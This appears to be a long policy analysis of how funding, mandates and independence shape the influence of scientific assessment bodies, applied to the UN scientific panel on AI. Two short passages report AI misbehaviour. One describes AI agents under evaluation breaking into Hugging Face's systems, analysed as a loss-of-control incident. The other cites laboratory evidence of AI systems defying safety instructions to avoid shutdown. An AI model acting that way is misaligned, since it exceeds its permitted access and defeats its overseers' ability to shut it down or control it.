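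### Does more money bring more influence?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. More money lets a body produce more reports, or better ones.
2. Governments make more use of a body whose reports are more numerous or better.
3. When governments use a report, it changes what they decide.

If all three hold, a body with more money will have more influence, other things being equal.

Money clearly affects output when a body has very little of it. IPBES could not start three planned reports in 2017, and the chemicals panel cannot hire anyone for its own programme until it has a fund. The effect is harder to see at higher budgets, since IPBES's authors wrote much of the Global Assessment in the platform's leanest years. Some of the money that matters is also held by other organisations, such as the national laboratories that sample fish.

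The link between better reports and greater use is weaker. IPBES's later reports had more funding than the Global Assessment but less effect, and the same report can be used more in the biodiversity convention than by national governments.

Even when governments use scientific advice, it does not reliably change their decisions. The countries that fish for mackerel accepted the advised total catch for 2025 and then declared quotas that together were well above it.

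So the argument supports a minimum budget, enough to finish reports before they are needed. The table shows no sign that another million dollars beyond that increases influence, but six bodies are too few to rule out a modest effect. Biodiversity may be a harder field, in which case IPBES may need all its money to achieve as much as it has.

### Five other explanations

Governments routinely ask the ozone panels, ICES and the Stockholm committee for advice, and all three have changed decisions. The Forum's participants chose their own topics, and governments built on the result only once. A *standing request* from decision-makers may help, but it doesn't seem to be enough, because governments and treaties request IPBES's reports too. Influence also seems to depend on whether a decision is due. When the biodiversity convention asked for the business report in 2018, no particular decision depended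 on it, and the report came out in 2026. Fisheries ministers, by contrast, must set limits every December. IPBES had the most influence when the convention was about to act, as with the pollinator report in 2016 and the Global Assessment before the 2022 framework.

A *narrow question* also goes with a good record, but not always. The Stockholm committee considers whether the treaty should control one chemical, and the parties can decide at one meeting. But IPBES's most influential report is also its broadest, and governments have exceeded the single catch figure that ICES gives for mackerel every year since 2010. A narrow question seems to help when one authority can settle it, and no such authority exists for mackerel.

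*Secure funding of any size* best matches the pattern of influence in the table. The bodies with assessed or contracted income have changed specific decisions, and those that depend on gifts have done less. But secure funding is not enough. The Rotterdam Convention shares a secretariat with the Stockholm Convention and also charges its parties by an agreed scale, yet it has failed since 2006 to list chrysotile asbestos. The Global Assessment also suggests that a single report can succeed without secure funding.

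The effect of secure funding is easier to see inside one organisation, where the members and mandate are the same for secure and voluntary money. By the end of 2025, the UN climate secretariat had received all of its €74.1 million core budget for 2024–2025, according to the UNFCCC. Its project fund, which depends on voluntary contributions, had received €130.2 million, or 60 per cent of the amount budgeted. The voluntary contributions were larger, but the secretariat could not plan on them. Donors also prefer to earmark their contributions. In 2022–2023, UNEP spent $174 million from its flexible Environment Fund against a budget of $200 million, and $490 million of earmarked money against a budget of $322 million.

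An independent secretariat explains little of the variation in the table. UNEP runs the secretariats for the ozone panels, the Stockholm committee and IPBES, yet the records of these bodies differ widely. Control over the text may matter more. The ozone experts decide the wording of their own reports, and ICES does not let its customers change its headline figure. But many members of the Stockholm committee work for ministries, and the parties have still acted on every chemical it recommended.

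The remaining explanation, an *easier underlying problem*, is the hardest to dismiss because it accounts for differences that budgets cannot. Governments phased out CFCs and then struggled to replace halon in aircraft, though the same ozone panels advised them on both with the same money and mandate. The same network of ICES scientists advises on stocks that the EU manages alone and on mackerel, where several governments must share the catch. But people usually judge how hard a problem was after they know how it turned out. Cutting the use of HFCs looked hard in advance, yet it has begun to fall.

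### Evidence from larger samples

Six bodies are too few to separate these explanations, so research on international organisations in general helps. However, almost none of it covers assessment bodies, and most of it measures something other than policy influence.

*Managers of Global Change*, edited by Biermann and Siebenhüner in 2009, is the closest in subject. Its contributors studied nine environmental bureaucracies, from the World Bank's environment department to the secretariats for the climate and desertification treaties. They looked for three kinds of influence: on what people know and believe, on the rules that governments negotiate, and on what countries are able to carry out. *The Ozone Secretariat*, the case study of the staff who serve the Montreal Protocol, examines the same three kinds and considers three possible causes: the structure of the problem, the formal setting in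 which the staff work, and the secretariat's people and procedures. Across the nine cases, the researchers gave most weight to the type of problem and to the staff's expertise, leadership and working culture, and less to formal design, so even a small secretariat could have considerable influence. The cases show in detail how staff gained influence, but nine cases cannot show how often each cause operates, and the researchers knew the outcomes when they weighed the causes.

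*Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) is a statistical study of 53 international organisations, most of them working on development, health, education, the environment or humanitarian aid. Lall measured performance using ratings that the British, Australian, Swedish, Dutch and Danish governments published between 2008 and 2013. Lall also scored how much freedom each organisation had in practice. The score was higher if the staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and prepared the agenda, if the governing body decided by majority, and if more of the income came from sources other than governments.

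Organisations with more freedom in practice performed better. The link was statistically significant in five of six analyses. The exception used the Danish ratings, which covered only 17 organisations. Neither the number of staff nor an organisation's formal freedom made a significant difference in any of the six, and formal freedom was only loosely related to freedom in practice. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme both had about 4,000 staff and almost universal membership, but when the British and Australian ratings were averaged, the programme was among the best and the FAO among the worst. The FAO's constitution lets members decide most matters by majority vote, but in practice they nearly always wait for consensus.

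Lall explains this by arguing that governments, more than wayward officials, keep organisations from doing their jobs. Governments set up an organisation for a common purpose and then use it for national ones. Lall's 2023 book extends the argument. According to the University of Oxford's *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory*, it traces real autonomy to alliances with non-state actors and to tasks that governments find hard to interfere with.

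Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, reached a similar result with a different measure. The study covers 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. Gray counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met and its members traded at least as much with each other as their size and distance predicted, and as a "zombie" if it met but its members traded less. By this measure about 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. Organisations were more often alive if their staff had real authority or if they were based in cities where good staff would want to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that American diplomats receive for hardship posts, which is a rough proxy for the quality of officials. Trade also depends on many things that no secretariat controls.

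*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) tracks a sample of 150 organisations, founded since 1815, until 2014. By then 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor and nine had merged into another organisation. Organisations with more than 50 staff were much less likely to die. Depending on the model, the coefficients imply that their risk in any year was between a tenth and a quarter of that of smaller organisations. Clauses that let members amend a treaty or withdraw from it had no clear effect.

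The way Debre and Dijkstra counted staff may exaggerate this result. They had exact numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among organisations that had failed. Where descriptions gave no sign of a large staff, they recorded the organisation as small. Some organisations may therefore count as small partly because they failed and left few records.

The findings on size conflict less than they seem to, because Lall measured how well organisations did their work and Debre and Dijkstra measured whether they lasted. A large staff may keep an organisation alive without making it useful, which is roughly what Gray means by a zombie. The ozone panels and the Stockholm committee have strong records with almost no staff, and they can rely on their treaties to keep them going. The Forum, which had a small office and no treaty, closed.

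Studies disagree about what kills international organisations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in *What Kills International Organizations?* (2021), used data on all organisations from 1815 to 2016 and concluded that outside shocks are a leading cause of death. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from wars between members, falling national incomes or shifts in power, and argued that shocks mainly destroy organisations with few staff. Large organisations can die too. In *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022), Dijkstra and Debre examined 21 that did. Losing a member is a shock whose effects vary. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that some kinds of withdrawal speed an organisation's death, while the departure of a region's dominant state can prompt reform. So the American withdrawal from IPBES need not be fatal,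 though the finding about reform concerns regional powers and IPBES is a global body.

Formal rules matter once governments apply them, which helps to explain why Lall's result also appears to conflict with the table. In the table, the Stockholm parties' formal duty to decide goes with the clearest record of influence. Those parties voted to list pentachlorophenol in 2015 over India's objection, whereas FAO members ignore their right to vote.

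*Means of bureaucratic influence* (Bauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that scholars still dispute how far, and under which conditions, international secretariats influence policy. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) suggests that policymakers compare an organisation's meetings and output with its own past, then ask whether output is low because governments do not want it or because the staff cannot deliver it. More money can help only in the second case. One of Gray's examples is the body that coordinated American aid to Europe after 1948. When the aid ran down in the 1950s, its members kept meeting but agreed on little until 1961, when they gave it new tasks and renamed it the OECD.

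### Did governments already want to act?

All of these comparisons may be confounded, because governments that care about a problem are likely to fund an expert body, give it a strong mandate and follow its advice. Government concern would then explain both the body's resources and its apparent influence, without either causing the other. Debre and Dijkstra raise this problem with their own result, noting that organisations may be strong because major powers invest in them.

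For the assessment bodies, this objection weakens the evidence on mandates more than the evidence on money. The table shows no link between money and influence, though a shared cause could still hide a real effect if governments spend most on the problems where advice has the least effect. The table does show a link between influence and a demanding mandate, but the governments that wrote the Montreal Protocol's review clause in 1987 already wanted to control CFCs, so the review may simply have reflected their determination.

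Lall was concerned that governments might give organisations more freedom because they had performed well, rather than freedom improving performance. To test this, Lall isolated the part of each organisation's freedom that came from the technical difficulty of its work, which governments do not hand out as a reward, and still found a link with performance. The method works only if technical difficulty has no effect of its own on performance, and Lall acknowledges that this can't be checked with data. Gray controlled for how similarly members voted at the UN, in case governments that disagreed had built weak organisations on purpose. Gray also doubts that governments would rent a building and hire staff for an organisation they expected to fail.

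For assessment bodies, better evidence comes from cases where governments wanted roughly the same thing but worked under different rules. The Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions are the best example. A majority in each has wanted to act on its committee's advice, but only the Stockholm parties can outvote the objectors. Lack of majority support therefore cannot explain why chrysotile has stayed off the Rotterdam list. The asbestos producers may have been unusually stubborn, so comparing chemicals that both committees have reviewed would be a stricter test.

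Majority voting lets willing governments go ahead without making the others comply. India accepts Stockholm Convention listings one by one, so the 2015 vote did not bind it. The ozone treaty may have been somewhat better at securing compliance from the United States, whose methyl bromide exemption shrank under yearly review.

The effect of money is harder to isolate, because a donor's enthusiasm and its payments usually rise and fall together. Researchers would need to find cuts unrelated to what governments thought of the advice. The American withdrawals of 2026 partly qualify, because the US view of climate and biodiversity science changed but Japan's and Brazil's did not. If Japan or Brazil then used IPBES reports less, that would suggest that the lost money and expertise mattered, but this evidence will take years to arrive. The UN Secretariat's hiring freeze of March 2025 was also unrelated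 to governments' views of the advice, because it applied across the whole organisation, whatever the merits of each office. One of the affected offices serves a scientific committee older than any UN body in the table.

### A check: the atomic radiation committee

The General Assembly created the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955, when fallout from weapons tests was alarming the public. It assesses where ionising radiation comes from, how much of it people receive and what it does to their health. Scientists from 31 countries meet once a year to approve its evaluations, and it reports to the Assembly.

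On paper, the committee has several of the features that went with influence elsewhere. Its question is fairly narrow, and its core income comes from the UN's regular budget, which all member states finance by an agreed scale. Governments don't have to respond to its reports, but the International Commission on Radiological Protection regularly uses them. The commission is an independent body whose recommended dose limits underlie radiation rules in most countries. It also draws on national studies, so the committee deserves only part of the credit for those limits. That is still considerable reach for a secretariat with a budget of $1,193,800 in 2025.

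The secretariat has long been short of staff. In 2008 the UN General Assembly noted that the committee's dependence on a single professional post remained unresolved. It had already asked the Secretary-General to report on how to ensure "sufficient, assured and predictable funding". UNEP, which hosts the secretariat, had opened a trust fund for voluntary contributions the year before.

The staff grew to eight posts by the end of 2025, four of them professional, but the Assembly also added countries to the committee, which made its sessions more expensive. In November 2018 one of the Assembly's main committees adopted a text asking the Secretary-General to strengthen support, avoid disruptions in staffing and cover the cost of any further members. United Nations budget papers record that he was to do all this "within existing resources", and the Assembly used almost the same words for the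 AI panel seven years later. The text also asked for someone who could stand in for the secretary, which proved useful when the secretary left in February 2026 and the deputy took over.

The disruptions still occurred. OIOS's *Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 four of the eight posts were vacant, including the secretary's, and another member of staff was on long-term sick leave. UNEP had chosen candidates for two of the vacancies, but the hiring freeze prevented them from starting. The secretariat used the trust fund to pay two temporary replacements until the money ran out. One left in January 2026 and the other in May.

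| Trust fund | Amount |
|---|---|
| Balance on 1 January 2024 | $345,064 |
| Received in 2024 and 2025, from ten countries | $232,656 |
| Spent in 2024 and 2025 | $490,791 |
| Balance on 31 December 2025 | $86,929 |
| Balance on 31 March 2026 | $3,651 |

Four evaluations fell behind schedule. The committee approved one on second cancers after radiotherapy in 2024, two years late. The other three were due in 2023. The committee approved the one on the public's exposure a year late, and those on cancer studies and on diseases of the circulatory system two years late. The last two were still unpublished in March 2026.

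Staff shortages only partly explain the delays. All four had missed their dates before the freeze began, and the secretariat also blamed slow contributions from the committee and the time experts needed to analyse complicated data. The freeze disrupted later work more, because the secretariat had to postpone the annual session planned for May 2026, so the committee could not set dates for new evaluations.

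Auditors found that UNEP had passed on the committee's budget in full and on time, although the committee's officers had complained of getting too little, too late. The approved budget rose by 17 per cent from 2024 to 2025, but about 83 per cent of it was for salaries and the secretariat was not allowed to hire. The problem began with governments paying late into the UN budget. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 billion budget for 2026 reflects deep cuts* describes the concern over cash flow that accompanied the 2026 cuts. An agreed scale secures a body's share of the budget, but it does not guarantee that the body can spend it. The ozone treaty's fund is also paid late, but its parties control the fund and can decide what to cut.

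The committee's influence has probably suffered little so far. The radiological protection commission revises its general recommendations slowly (the last two sets date from 1990 and 2007), so a report that is two years late can still be in time, whereas advice on a fish stock would be worthless after the same delay. A long vacancy would be more serious, because the committee could not meet to start the evaluations that the next revision will need.

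The committee also saw a threat to its independence. In June 2025 it told the General Assembly that UNEP seemed to be moving from administrative support towards making the committee serve UNEP's own programme. Differences of approach delayed the trust fund's plan for 2025–2026 until 4 May 2026, when a third of the period was left. Since then the secretariat has sent the plan to governments with a request for regular contributions, and several have indicated pledges. UNEP has asked for exceptions to the hiring limits and begun recruiting for key posts, including the secretary's. The memorandum that is supposed to set out who is responsible for what dates from February 1977. UNEP has accepted the auditors' only recommendation, which is to agree with the committee on a document that does this.

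## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no budget line or posts of its own, but it published a first report four months after its first meeting. The atomic radiation committee, which the General Assembly also created, has its own line in the UN budget, yet half of its posts were empty in March 2026.

### What the resolution provides

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve three-year terms. The Secretary-General proposes candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so during their terms. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing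 country, and up to three vice-chairs.

The panel's main duty is to write one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It can also issue shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. The panel presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of at most two days for governments, companies and other groups. The Dialogue takes no decisions and ends with a summary by its co-chairs.

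Military uses are outside the panel's remit, though UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested otherwise in February 2026. Asked about AI in war zones at a press conference, he said he hoped the panel would clarify what was happening (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). But the panel's first report (2026) left the subject out, citing the resolution.

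The resolution relies on the UN system's existing staff and on voluntary gifts to support the panel. These gifts can come from companies and must be made public.

The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. That review falls in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The panel will probably have published only one full annual report by then. Minkara reports that its members' terms run until 11 February 2029, so the Assembly could end the panel about halfway through them.

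### What the resolution leaves out

The resolution does not give the panel a plenary, rules of procedure or a budget, and it obliges nobody to respond to the report. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes how this came about in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to guide the panel's administration lightly and have more say over who joined it. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text.

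The co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to write the rules on evidence, review and conflicts of interest and apply them to themselves and their colleagues. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a council that could review the panel's reports, but the resolution did not create one.

The AI panel has no plenary that could block it, so its members could start work within weeks, whereas the chemicals panel's members spent their first plenary session blocking one another. But the AI panel also has no body that can approve a budget, and no government has accepted its findings in the way that IPBES's members accept a report.

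The AI panel's lack of money was a choice. Under the General Assembly's rules, members should see a cost estimate before voting on a resolution that involves new spending. When the Assembly created a 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024, governments received a separate statement of how it would affect the UN budget. The AI resolution provided for support from existing resources, so formally there was no new spending to estimate.

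The nuclear war panel was approved although France, Russia and Britain voted against it, while the AI resolution passed by consensus. Leaving funding out of the AI resolution probably made consensus easier to reach. The comparison is imperfect because the nuclear war panel has only one report to deliver, which is easier to cost than a standing body.

### The first year

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. The Assembly appointed Guterres's nominees in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The other 74 UN members abstained or did not vote. Guterres called the appointment a "foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI" (Euronews, 2026).

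Two American scientists sit on the panel in a personal capacity, but their government's opposition matters more than a single lost vote. According to the panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. American and Chinese companies develop nearly all the leading general-purpose models.

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They formed seven working groups on subjects from the science of AI to child safety. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings, and one volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule.

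UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records how the co-chairs described the work to the General Assembly on 19 June. Most members had two or three meetings a week, with their working group, in a weekly session of the whole panel and, towards the end, in a small editorial group. They met in person once during the drafting, for three days in Madrid in April, and settled the report's structure and scope there. Bengio called that meeting an unequivocal success and asked governments to fund more: "It's necessary to continue funding such initiatives, please."

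The preliminary report came out on 1 July, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. It mainly warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on limited evidence or wait until it may be too late. Several of its 386 references are duplicates, which is understandable in a report written in about four months. Ressa told the Assembly that the report represented "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists who must agree tend to move towards the centre.

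Governments asked the co-chairs for more than the panel can easily give. The Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, asked whether to expect "concrete and actionable recommendations", although the panel may not prescribe policy. The European Union suggested nine topics for thematic briefs.

The first brief followed on 21 September. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel identified three conditions that had come together in the incident: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel judged that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of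 control.

The brief appeared within months of the incident, whereas IPBES took almost three years to write its business report. The panel released the brief as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The first full report is due before the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York in May 2027.

### Staff, donors and a rough budget

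The preliminary report names 21 people in the secretariat. Nine work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, including its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the secretariat in addition to a much larger job. Two of the nine handle fundraising and logistics, and three handle communications. Three editors and drafters come from the United Nations University. The remaining nine are rapporteurs lent by UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's human rights and peacekeeping departments and its industrial development agency. The list does not show how much time they spend on the panel's work, and few of the rapporteurs are likely to work on it full time.

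The same page lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy funded by eBay's founder. It gives no sums and does not separate cash from in-kind support. Spain's support presumably included the Madrid meeting. The secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without the donors, so "existing resources" were not enough even for the first four months.

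At the February press conference, a journalist reminded Guterres that the UN was short of cash and asked how it would support the panel. Guterres expected there would be plenty of ways to find the money and urged governments to pay their dues. But the resources that existed when the Assembly passed the resolution have since shrunk, so the panel's support can fall without anyone deciding to reduce it. The UN cut its 2026 budget deeply and had already frozen hiring. UNESCO, which lends three of the nine rapporteurs, is due to lose the United States as a member at the end of December 2026.

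A rough budget shows that the panel would need little money. If all 40 members travelled to two meetings a year at the ozone panels' average of about $4,060 a trip, travel would cost about $325,000 a year. The table assumes eight full-time staff, as many as the atomic radiation committee has. The lower staff figure uses that committee's average salary cost of about $124,000 a post, and the higher one uses about $250,000, which the IPCC's Geneva office appears to pay. The table values members' time at the $70 an hour used earlier for IPCC authors, assuming eight hours a week for 48 weeks.

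| Item | Low estimate | High estimate | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to two meetings | $325,000 | $325,000 | Donors |
| Eight staff | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | UN offices that lend people, and donors |
| Total cash | $1.3 million | $2.3 million | |
| Members' time, not in the total | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | Members and their employers |

Travel would account for between a seventh and a quarter of the cash. If the fund paid only for members from developing countries, as the ozone treaty's fund does, travel would cost about half as much, because roughly half the members are from those countries. Cancelling one meeting a year would save at most about $160,000, and the panel would lose what Bengio thought was its most productive time.

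The estimate leaves out translation, venues and the cost of organising outside review. Even so, the panel would need only a fraction of the $7–8 million that IPBES spends. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* stated that members receive no pay, and their time may be worth about as much as the staff's.

### The report that Britain hosts

The International AI Safety Report covers some of the same ground as the UN panel with a simpler arrangement. The British government commissioned it after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. According to the UK government, its advisory panel has representatives from 30 countries, including Britain, and from the EU and the UN. The countries nominate the panel's members but do not negotiate the text. The secretariat is based in Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The 2024 interim edition, the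 UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, also lists one secretariat member at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

The interim edition came out in May 2024, six months after the summit. A first full report followed in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The British government pays most of the cost through the institute, but none of the editions includes the amount.

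The UN panel may be the best-documented user of the International AI Safety Report so far. The panel's preliminary report cites the 2026 edition several times and takes the idea of the evidence dilemma from it. Bengio is involved in both efforts, and Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras sits on the UN panel and is listed in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*.

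Because Britain alone hosts the International AI Safety Report, the report has a settled staff and does not have to look for donors. It also covers a narrower subject, the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel has to cover topics ranging from farming to children's rights. But Britain could stop paying after any election or spending review, and no other government would be bound to take over. The report has no formal standing at the UN, and the United States did not back the second edition. Britain's involvement may also make some governments regard the report as a Western product, whatever the nationality of its authors.

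The two bodies could divide the work. The Safety Report could assess the technical evidence on risk, and the UN panel could rely on it and spend more of its members' time on jobs, languages, human rights and the needs of poorer countries. The preliminary report already has material on these, including a warning that machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The division would suit developing countries, whose questions to the co-chairs were mostly about access to the technology. But both bodies would then depend heavily on Bengio's judgement and one government's money.

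### The dispute over independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence from industry or governments. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture, but objected that outsiders had to take the panel's independence on trust.

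Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The count does not cover companies in other countries. In June, the European Union asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest and keeps members' employers out of its internal discussions.

According to the UN's *FAQ*, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests and serve in a personal capacity. As UN experts on mission, they also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. These rules would stop a company from telling an employee what to write, but they do less about an employee who already shares the company's outlook. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel had not published its members' declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts'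 declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish each member's declaration and set rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion.

One argument for including people from companies is that they know how the systems work. The ozone technology panel drew much of its authority from industry engineers. Four members out of forty also cannot outvote the rest. However, a panel that works by consensus may soften a sentence to satisfy a few people, and readers can detect this more easily if the panel publishes minority views. The resolution does not require it to publish them, but the panel describes its mandate as recording both disagreement and consensus. The preliminary report mostly presents an agreed view and states that no member is expected to endorse every point.

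The panel's independence from governments looks stronger. Tucker and colleagues thought it was unclear whether states could filter the panel's findings, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The UN says the findings are not subject to its review or approval. According to the preliminary report, the panel had full discretion over the content, and no delegation negotiated the text. The panel is more exposed to government pressure when it needs money or when the Assembly decides on its future.

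Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and member states preferred to draw on an inter-agency group rather than have the digital technologies office run the secretariat. Guterres nevertheless put Gill, who heads that office, in charge of coordination, with staff from several agencies. As a safeguard, the three drafters answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University only on administration. Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between the scientific work and the whole secretariat, because the digital technologies office has its own policy mandate.

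The atomic radiation committee's quarrel with UNEP suggests that such arrangements should be put in writing before a dispute begins. The AI panel already has reason to do this, because in July the ITU, one of the agencies that lend it staff, convened a separate AI commission. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, and Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that Amazon's chief executive was also a member. The chemical safety forum lost its role after governments moved the same discussions to a newer body, and the AI panel could lose attention in the same way.

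The argument about donors intensified in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. These ties do not show that a donor changed a finding. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach, published four days earlier, criticized OpenAI, concluding that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But the panel could have answered the charge more easily if it had already published the amounts and conditions of the gifts it had received.

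Independence is hard to maintain in this field. Tech Policy Press, which published Tucker and colleagues' criticism, has received a grant from the Omidyar Network, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The article's page discloses both ties, but readers could not find comparable information about the panel's own members.

### Four ways to pay for the panel

Among the older bodies, influence was more consistently associated with secure income than with large income. The AI panel's income is neither secure nor large, but the panel could get secure income in several ways.

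A *regular budget line* would make all UN members share the cost by the agreed scale, ending the dependence on four donors. It would also show governments what the panel costs, as they saw for the nuclear war panel. The United States could not veto it, but the Assembly's budget committee prefers to decide by consensus, and a fight there could spoil the agreement the panel rests on. A budget line also does not guarantee that anyone can be hired, as the atomic radiation committee discovered. The most useful version would be small, perhaps three or four posts that belong to the panel, with permission to fill them during a hiring freeze. It would cost between $400,000 and $1 million a year.

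A *pooled multi-year fund* could start sooner, because it needs no vote. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that no government's gift can be tied to a particular output. Ten governments giving $150,000 a year each would raise $1.5 million, enough for the low estimate above. Japan already gives IPBES more than that. The main difficulty is the review in the Assembly's next session, since few finance ministries will commit to funding a body until 2029 if it might end in 2028. IPBES's history also suggests that the same few governments would end up paying. The fund would need published rules on conditions from the start, because an argument over conditions helped to stop the chemicals panel from getting a fund.

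*Hosted support units* would give the panel more stable staffing than the present loans. Each of the seven working groups could have one or two people at a university or public institute, paid by the host and answerable to the panel. Japan spends about CHF 1 million a year on its IPCC unit, but the AI panel would need much smaller ones. Hosts would have to be countries that can afford it, and those with strong AI institutes often have AI companies to protect. A host can also withdraw, as the United States did from the IPCC. Pairing a richer host with a developing country, as the IPCC does, would reduce both risks and give the panel staff in regions where evidence on AI's effects is scarce.

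*Company money* is the easiest to find, and the resolution explicitly invites it. The sums are trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But other assessment bodies that took industry's help usually dealt with many firms, or with firms that had less to lose from a single finding. Frontier AI comes from a handful of companies, and the panel has already assessed an incident at one of them by name. Publishing the gifts would let critics count them but would not make the panel look less dependent. The damage to the panel's reputation would probably outweigh the value of the money, even if no donor asked for anything. If governments want companies to pay, a compulsory charge that the companies cannot vary or withdraw would be safer, although it would need legislation.

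None of these options would cost much by the standards of the UN, but all of them leave open who will use the reports.

### A body that asks and decides

The bodies with the best records regularly answered questions from an authority that had decisions to make. Nobody puts such questions to the AI panel, which chooses its own topics. The Dialogue cannot act as that authority, because it is only a forum for discussion.

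The review of the Global Digital Compact is the nearest thing to a decision that the panel's work could inform. Under the resolution, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are to consult governments and agree "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance" as a contribution to that review. The panel's first full report should come out just before this negotiation, much as IPBES's Global Assessment came out before the talks on the biodiversity framework. The panel could ask the co-chairs now which points governments expect to dispute, and address those first.

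Britain may offer another opening. On 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants a G20 deal in 2027, when Britain chairs the group (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). The proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

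If governments agreed to disclose incidents, someone would have to compare and interpret the disclosures, and the September brief shows that the panel can do this quickly. The G20 could ask the panel the same question every year, such as which of the past year's incidents the existing safeguards would have failed to stop. A repeated question with a fixed date would resemble the standing requests that ICES receives for advice on fish stocks.

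This may not happen, for several reasons. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, and the United States voted against the panel's members. Britain could also turn to its own AI Security Institute or to the International AI Safety Report, which it already controls or hosts. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, and its agreements are not usually binding, so nobody would have to act on the answer. Countries outside the G20 might also resent a UN panel taking its questions from a smaller group. A General Assembly request supported by the G20 would meet that last objection.

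The European Union has a stronger link between scientific advice and regulation. Under its AI Act, a separate scientific panel can send a formal alert to the EU's AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk, and the office has powers to investigate. This arrangement works only inside one legal system, and the UN has no regulator for its panel to alert.

### Where the comparison fails

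Ozone, fish stocks and toxic chemicals change slowly enough for experts to review them every one to four years. The preliminary report cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks become three to eight times longer between annual reports. Evidence about the systems' behaviour can change as fast. In July, the preliminary report's evidence of AI systems violating safety instructions to avoid being shut down came from laboratories. Within twelve weeks, the panel was writing about a breach of a real company's systems.

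Governments may also act too quickly for an annual report to help. Tucker and colleagues describe how a US export-control directive forced the AI company Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide in June 2026. The suspension lasted 18 days, and a panel whose members meet by video a few times a week could at best have produced a brief after it ended.

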